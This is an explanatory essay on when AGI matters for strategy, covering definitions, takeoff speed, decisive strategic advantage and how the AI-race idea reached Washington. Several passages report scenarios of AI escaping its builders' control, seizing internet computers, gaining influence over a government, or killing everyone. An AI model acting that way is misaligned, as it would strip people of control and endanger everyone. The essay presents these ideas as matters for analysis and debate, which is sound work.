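# When AGI Matters for Strategy: Achievability, Sudden Arrival and Decisive Advantage

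## What AGI is, and the three conditions under which it would matter for strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the great majority of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, whereas a general system would carry its ability over from one kind of task to another, including tasks nobody trained it for. Generality is separate from level of ability, and AGI needs both. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

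Several leading AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and states, firms and people concerned with the long-term future have built much of their planning around its arrival. A common claim, which may be wrong, is that such planning makes sense only if three conditions hold: someone can build AGI, it arrives quickly enough to count as an event, and whoever has it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If any of these fails, the argument goes, AGI is only a name for a period of ordinary progress and needs no special strategy.

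### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in writing about war. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used it in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where someone would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether such machines could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, not whether they were conscious or resembled a brain. He reasoned that people, rather than materials or technology, limit industrial production and military operations, because they tire, go home, make mistakes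 and sometimes refuse to fight. If machines replaced them, a state would have a war machine that it could order into action without delay or resistance.

Hardly anyone noticed when Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, a group of researchers planning a book in 2001 wanted a name for machines with the full range of human intelligence, because by then "artificial intelligence" could mean a spam filter. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase, and the group settled on it in 2002. About three years later, Gubrud correctly pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it before them.

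The second coinage is the one that spread, and jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the term's history, still dates the phrase to 2002. Ben Goertzel, who wanted the term for the book's title, also used it in a more demanding sense, for systems that have some self-understanding and self-control and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built.

OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both this definition and Gubrud's from 1997 compare machines with people. Gubrud's is about what a system can do, so a machine locked in a laboratory would qualify once it could run a factory or plan a battle. OpenAI's is about work, and so about AI's effect on the economy. Which work has economic value changes over time, and will change faster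 if machines take over much of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, add that OpenAI's wording does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

Some later definitions leave out capability and use economic results instead. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that tests advanced AI models, includes definitions based on $100 billion in profits and 10% world economic growth. These thresholds are easy to check, but a company's profits depend on price competition and the skill of its salespeople as well as on how capable its AI is.

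Definitions of AGI differ enough to change plans. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues argue that such gaps arise partly because automating labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. They separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then firms build it into products and workflows; finally it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

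Whether AGI has arrived depends on how the term is defined, as two claims made in September 2026 showed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Musser notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

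For strategy, the consequences of an AI system matter more than whether it is called AGI, and planners can ask about those consequences directly. The arrival of AGI is a poor trigger for policy if the people closest to it cannot agree on whether it has happened, and some critics conclude that the term is too vague to use.

### What it would take for AGI to matter

AGI is strategically relevant if expecting it should change what an actor does now, compared with planning for steadily improving AI. This test is demanding because steady improvement can justify precautions by itself. For example, a government should harden its power grid against AI-assisted hackers in either case. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may come before AGI, however it is defined. Precautions against them may be urgent, but that is not a reason to organise strategy around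 AGI.

OpenAI's charter contains a commitment that does pass the test. OpenAI promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise would make no sense for a somewhat better chatbot. It makes sense only if the last stretch before AGI differs in kind from the years before it, and OpenAI thought it would because a late race might leave no time for safety precautions.

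OpenAI has since put less emphasis on AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, once made AGI a contractual trigger. Asked about Astra, Brockman said that the trigger was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's new statement of principles also puts less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But in *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods in which it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. Here again, a firm would hardly plan for such periods if it expected AI development to continue as before.

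The three conditions are meant to identify when such a departure from ordinary planning is justified. Achievability means that science and engineering can produce AGI within the period for which an actor is planning. A ministry with a ten-year plan can ignore AGI that will arrive in sixty years. Suddenness concerns how much time actors have to react. This condition is met if AGI comes as a threshold, meaning a level of capability at which consequences change sharply, so that crossing it is an event to plan around. Decisiveness means that having AGI first gives its holder power that rivals cannot resist or win back.

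These conditions do not always occur together. Three companies might reach AGI in the same month, which would be sudden but leave none of them ahead. A country might gradually gain a lead over twenty years that its rivals could no longer challenge. A technology can also be achievable but bring neither sudden change nor a quick decisive advantage. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption.

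The three conditions also require different kinds of evidence. Achievability is largely a question for people who study machine learning. Suddenness depends on the rate of progress and what could speed it up or slow it down. Decisiveness is as much a question of military and economic history as of computer science. Someone with a strong record on one question may have no special expertise on the others.

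In 1997, Gubrud already distinguished the likelihood of a decisive lead from the fear of one. He thought it implausible that any nation would gain a large unilateral lead in molecular manufacturing, the technology at the centre of his paper, and he expected advanced AI to lead to much the same dilemmas. Yet he also thought that rivals would fear such a lead, and that this fear was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. The paper that introduced the term AGI therefore describes how strategy could change because of an advantage he considered implausible. Scholars of war and diplomacy have recently returned to the subject, including Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

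### Takeoff, discontinuity and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* framed much of this debate, instead defined a fast takeoff as minutes to days, a moderate one as months to years, and a slow one as decades to centuries.

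Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. As Sarma and colleagues summarise him, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be slow because they define the word differently.

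Takeoff is also distinct from diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across firms, sectors and countries. AI might improve enormously inside a few laboratories while work in offices and factories changes little.

A discontinuity is a jump well above what past progress would have predicted, and its size is naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If scores on a test rose by four points a year for a decade and a single new model then added forty, the jump would equal ten years of progress. Progress can also be rapid without a discontinuity. According to METR's measurements, the length of software task that leading models could finish on their own half of the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace it grows roughly elevenfold in two years, but this growth could have been predicted by extending the earlier trend.

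AGI might arrive suddenly because it breaks from the trend, or because the trend itself is so steep that governments and firms have no time to adjust. How sudden it seems also depends on the observer. Researchers inside a company may see smooth progress for a year while the public sees nothing until the company releases the result.

Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Being the world's richest company or strongest army is not enough. How much superiority is needed also depends on what rivals have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. A smaller lead may still be worth having, but rivals can hope to close it.

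The definition does not require the holder to act. Gubrud doubted that the leaders of a democracy would start an unprovoked war, even against a large rival whose nuclear weapons they had already neutralised. But the rival could not count on that and would have to plan for an attack.

### An illustrative calculation

A numerical example shows how the conditions fit together, though its numbers are illustrative and not a forecast. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AGI is achievable within the planning period and arrives. If it arrives, the chance that it arrives suddenly is 0.3. A sudden arrival has a 0.5 chance of being decisive, and a gradual one has a 0.2 chance.

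| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and decisive | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.120 |
| Sudden, not decisive | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.120 |
| Gradual and decisive | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.112 |
| Gradual, not decisive | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.448 |
| No AGI in the period | 1 − 0.8 | 0.200 |

A planner who accepts the three conditions and multiplies their probabilities gets a 0.12 chance of a decisive advantage, but this counts only sudden arrival. Gradual arrival adds 0.112, for a total of 0.232. It adds nearly as much because it is more than twice as likely as sudden arrival, though much less likely to be decisive. If the planner became certain that AGI would arrive gradually, the chance of a decisive advantage would be 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, which is higher than her original 0.12.

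Counting only one of the two routes to a decisive advantage can change a planner's decision. Suppose a precaution costs one unit of money whatever happens and averts a loss only if someone gains a decisive advantage. Counting one route puts the chance of that at 0.12, so the precaution is worth buying if the loss averted is more than about 8.3 units. Counting both routes raises the chance to 0.232 and lowers the threshold to about 4.3 units. If the loss is between those two figures, a planner who counts only one route will reject a precaution that is worth its cost.

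Suddenness raises the stakes, but it isn't necessary for AGI to matter for strategy. In these numbers it raises the chance of decisiveness from 0.2 to 0.5, and it also shortens the time in which anyone could respond, which the table leaves out. How close suddenness comes to being necessary depends on the chance that a gradual arrival proves decisive, which gets little attention. If that chance were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the probability that AGI arrives gradually and proves decisive would fall to about 0.011, and the three-condition claim would be very nearly right.

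The other rows also raise problems for the claim, so it needs to be tested as well as applied. The largest, at 0.448, is a world in which AGI arrives gradually and gives nobody a decisive advantage. The claim implies that this world calls for no special strategy. Yet machines there can do the great majority of human cognitive work, so at least some governments, companies or workers would probably have reason to prepare differently for it. Even in the bottom row, where AGI never comes, states that expect it might race for it, much as Gubrud feared.

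People who have thought hard about AGI fill in the table very differently. In the most dramatic view, AI that does AI research speeds up progress so much that no one can resist whoever reaches AGI first. Others expect the change to take years but still consider AGI central to strategy, because gradual gains can add up to overwhelming power or a loss of human control. A third camp, which includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, denies that AGI is a milestone, because they think AI's effects depend on putting it to use, which is slow.

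## The case that AGI arrives suddenly and gives its first holder decisive power

In the most dramatic view of AGI, achievability brings the other two conditions with it. The reasoning has four premises:

1. General capability includes the ability to do AI research.
2. AI that improves AI shortens each next step.
3. A small lead in time therefore becomes a large lead in ability.
4. A large lead in ability becomes power over rivals.

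Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine" and trace it through statements by company executives, researchers and policy writers. They point out that the doctrine needs a fifth premise, that the people who build such a system can keep it under their control.

### Good's argument of 1965

Premises 1 and 2 go back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).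 He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. He thought building it would require a better understanding of the human brain and proposed a theory of how groups of neurons hold memory and meaning, but the argument for an explosion doesn't depend on that theory.

Premise 1 follows from Good's definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats AI researchers at AI research. But he was defining what people now call superintelligence. For AGI, the premise is an empirical claim, since a system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still be poor at the few that limit progress in AI research. The evidence for the premise has grown stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and calls this arguably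 an early stage of the process Good described.

Premise 2 is harder to establish. Good's reasoning shows that a better machine can follow, but not how soon. Suppose the first new generation takes a year. If each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of generations fits within five years. If each takes 25% longer, the tenth alone takes more than seven years, and there is no intelligence explosion.

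### Bostrom on the speed of a takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tries to fill this gap in its fourth chapter. Bostrom measures the time from when a system matches an ordinary adult with the usual books and computers to when it far exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. Between those points, the system's rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort produces little progress.

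He gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A project can buy more computers and run more copies of its software. A system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. If a single missing idea has held a project back, finding it might take the system from below human level to far above it in a single step.

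Optimisation power, meanwhile, should rise, because success attracts money and researchers. At some point the system supplies more of the effort than its makers and the rest of the world combined, which Bostrom calls the crossover. In one of his examples, ability, *I*, doubles every 18 months under a constant human effort, *c*, because recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. If the system then adds effort equal to its own ability, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*, and the crossover comes when *I* = *c*. From there, multiplying ability by *k* takes 18 × log₂(2*k*/(*k* + 1)) months.

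| Ability relative to the crossover | Months needed with human effort alone | Months needed once the AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 60 | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 120 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 times | 179 | just under 18 |

The time in the right-hand column stays below 18 months, however large the multiple. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and said physical limits would end the process at some point.

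The result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, ability grows exponentially, which may be very fast, but each doubling takes as long as the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the two cancel out and ability grows in a straight line, even though the AI does all the research on itself. Premise 2 therefore requires both that AI does AI research and that improvements become easier to find, relative to the AI's own ability, as it improves. Bostrom conceded that nobody knew how recalcitrance would change. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely but did not rule out a slow one. Later attempts to measure the returns to AI research bear on this question.

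Many critics attack premise 2. *Superintelligence 6*, from a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, breaks his argument into ten steps and finds one especially doubtful: that fast progress at human level would either explode by itself or soon reach the crossover. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement would come 1.0005 times faster. Most organisations are far from producing most of their own inputs.

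A participant in the same discussion doubted that easy gains would remain, asking why a human-level system that reads very fast would not already have read the internet. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text long before anyone called them human-level, so that source of sudden improvement is largely gone.

Other objections to premise 2 concern physical and economic limits. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among those who think arguments for the premise assume accelerating growth without enough support. It also cites work by Whitfill and Wu on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent very rapid progress. Amadori and colleagues report defenders' reply that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. That may be right, but factories take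 time to build, so a takeoff that has to wait for them is unlikely to be over in days.

### From a head start to an unbeatable lead

Premise 3 depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. Bostrom estimated typical head starts from six Cold War technologies. The leader was ahead of its nearest rival by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for the missile with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be shorter than any of these leads, so the first project would finish before the next one began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

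The outcome is less obvious for takeoffs of intermediate length. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its rival. Their takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Because progress speeds up near the end, an ordinary head start may be enough to give the leader decisive power.

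Bostrom knew that followers usually catch up by copying, but he expected copying to become harder if they fell too far behind to understand what the leader was doing. An AI project might also keep its secrets better than a human organisation, since software has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a similar forecast to investors. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would gain a lead that no rival could close later. Anthropic was raising money and so had a reason to make this claim, but the forecast attaches a date to premise 3, which lets readers compare it with the actual gaps between rivals.

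Christiano disputed premise 3 in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a technical lead does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and normally gains more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

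The 10,000-fold figure is out of date because it depends on the size of the team, and American companies are now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. A project with $100 billion a year would need a 100-fold jump to reach the same output, which is still enormous but much less implausible. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it, since outmatching the world's armies might be enough. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably be decisive, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom mainly about premise 2, because he doubts the jump more than its consequences.

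### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated premises 2 and 3 in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a head start in self-improving tools could take over the world, Engelbart should have had a decent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation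 was that tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

He also said that a winner pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and less far ahead when information leaks or firms need one another's products. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth. He thought farming and industry produced much less lopsided results mainly because knowledge leaked more. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

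Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. He asked why the human brain took over the world and Engelbart did not. His main answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, so its early gains would leave fewer computers for its rivals.

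Yudkowsky also thought that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They put a dull person at one end and Einstein at the other, although the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could therefore spend years progressing through the animal range, looking stupid, and then cross the whole human range in about a month. Even if its progress were smooth, people would experience it as a jump. In a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast the dispute as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and described the subject as an open problem.

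Hanson replied that he saw no reason why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools. Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because his tools saved his staff some time but people still had to supply the ideas. The feedback was therefore about as weak as in the Google example. An AI that did a researcher's whole job would supply the ideas too, so improving it would speed up further improvements. If its owner ran a million copies, they could also form a large community within one company. Thousands of small insights might still be necessary, but that company could collect them all. Hanson's objection is strongest if many of those insights come from customers, suppliers and experiments outside the laboratory, where extra copies would help less.

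### Aschenbrenner's geopolitical version

Bostrom's leading contender might be a company, a state or a small group of programmers. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies the reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China and defends premise 4 in unusually concrete terms.

Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft were enough to produce this result. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of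 military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

This calculation supports a decisive advantage more easily for a lead of years than for a lead of months. If a century of progress happens in a decade, each year brings ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of technology, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A six-month lead is worth only five years. For it to be worth 20, progress would have to run at 40 times its old rate. Aschenbrenner says "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, he thinks the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deploys them widely, for example by hacking an enemy's forces into paralysis.

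Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, since a state that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove this obstacle and that "it would simply be no contest". He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of drones the size of mice could get behind enemy lines unnoticed and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

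The political scientist James Fearon disputes premise 4. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The Gulf War doesn't test this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a state with a six-month lead in AI might have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow things down, but he thinks a decisive military advantage would not require godlike advances.

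Older precedents are no clearer. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. When Grace's reading group discussed the Spanish conquests, some participants objected that disease and many local allies had also helped the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that an AGI would find human allies too. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 as a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use, but one member of the reading group doubted that a few bombs could have broken the Soviet Union, which had survived the German invasion.

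Theft threatens premise 3, and Aschenbrenner takes it more seriously than most of his critics do. He considered security at American laboratories so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues conclude that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner concludes instead that the laboratories must lock down at once. He wants a large lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were trustworthy, while one two months ahead would feel unable to.

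### If the leader's advantage can only grow

If premises 2 and 3 hold for states, the state with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its advantage grows until it is decisive, and access to AI outweighs almost every other source of power. A race between superpowers then has three likely endings: one side wins outright, people lose control of the AI, or a side that sees itself losing attacks while it still can. The easier it is to watch the leader's progress, the sooner the follower learns that waiting weakens its position. Countries too small to compete can do little except side with one superpower, hope that it wins without a war or a loss of control, and then accept whatever it decides.

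Astral Codex Ten gives the example of China considering strikes on American data centres, as it might if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would go to war over this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one country could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in the other.

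The possible loss of control challenges the fifth premise. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, but he does not think its builders would hold that power. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the companion site to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody knows how to give such a machine the preferences they want. Rendall and colleagues argue more cautiously that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become the dominant power. Yudkowsky's objection is more damaging for strategy than Hanson's, because it implies that winning the race would kill everyone, while Hanson's implies only that a country that races would gain less than it hoped.

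### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They were that AGI was imminent ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoffs"), and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance ("decisive strategic advantage"). Together they repeat the argument made from Good to Aschenbrenner and add that AGI is near. Applied to China, they became a strategy in which the United States had to reach AGI first and use its control over advanced chips to slow China down.

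The three beliefs probably did more to justify and extend that policy than to start it. American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Transformer attributes the administration's approach partly to concern about AGI, and at least one of the people it connects with the controls, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But by Transformer's own chronology, the three beliefs caught on more widely only after the controls had begun.

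Several organisations helped spread these beliefs. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded two influential research centres, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. Essays by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were widely read in 2024. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

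Transformer's headline accuses companies of promoting the race for profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against AI regulation. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

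These facts are good reasons to distrust a company's account of what China is doing. They have little bearing on the four premises, which Good and Bostrom set out long before anyone could use them to sell chips or lobby Congress. The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic uses the race with China to argue for tighter export controls, while the chip maker Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since the slogan of a race with China is used to support both policies, its appeal can't come from the details of takeoff theory.

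Parts of the government still saw AI as a race after abandoning the theory of sudden, decisive AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI official, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. By that definition, the race has no finish line, and selling chips to China can count as part of winning.

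## The case that AGI matters even if it arrives gradually

Officials in Washington who gave up the theory that AGI would arrive suddenly and be decisive could go on treating AI as a contest for market share. But others who also reject a sudden arrival think AI will change the world over several years, and that anyone who waits for a single dramatic event will have waited too long.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

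Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. His test of a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The same pattern applies to earlier stages, so output should double over eight years before it doubles over two. The test specifies the order of these doublings but not when they happen.

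He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best one, so it usually comes first. If a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact, much of the upheaval begins before AGI exists. For instance, AI that could raise economic growth to 50% a year should arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%. By the time anyone has the strongest systems, rivals have strong ones too and governments are alarmed. Someone who expects a fast takeoff instead imagines a project close to decisive power while the rest of the world looks much as it did in 2018.

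Christiano counted nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to gradual progress. The objection he thought best is that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have nothing close to a human civilisation. If AI just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the change would come all at once. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI useful. Today's coding agents support his answer, since companies came to rely on them before people agreed on whether AGI had arrived. The economic half of his argument is not yet confirmed, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

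A slow takeoff would still be far faster than any economic growth on record, though its gradual acceleration would fit the historical pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for any period in which output doubled in *n* years without having first doubled in 4*n* years or less. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. There have been none since, so a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be the first in five thousand years. That is some evidence against a faster takeoff, but the ancient figures are sparse and the world economy has not sped up many times.

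The definition also includes scenarios that would feel sudden to anyone living through them. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the combined output is as follows:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
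| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in the fifth year alone, and the takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first. But a finance ministry would see an unremarkable 2% growth in year 1, and four years later the economy would be doubling annually.

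Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone within seconds, so output would never double in four years beforehand. Kokotajlo's less extreme objection is that a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, will probably come before economic growth speeds up. An AI could gain influence over a government, for example, without producing more goods. Christiano chose output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. If Kokotajlo is right, planners who rely on output may get no warning, even if the technology improves smoothly.

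### What a one-year lead is worth

Many people took Christiano's view to mean that nobody would gain a decisive advantage, because in a gradual takeoff rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He granted that AI might be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster and with many competing projects.

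He argued that a 30-year lead in technology during the industrial era would have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage, and technology companies fairly often have leads that long.

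AGI could matter even if it arrives gradually, because faster growth makes a lead of the same length a larger advantage. Suppose two rivals follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If their technology improves by 3% a year, the leader's is 3% better, but if it improves by 100% a year, the leader's is twice as good. Being about 2.4 times as good as a rival takes a 30-year lead at 3% growth and a 15-month lead at 100%.

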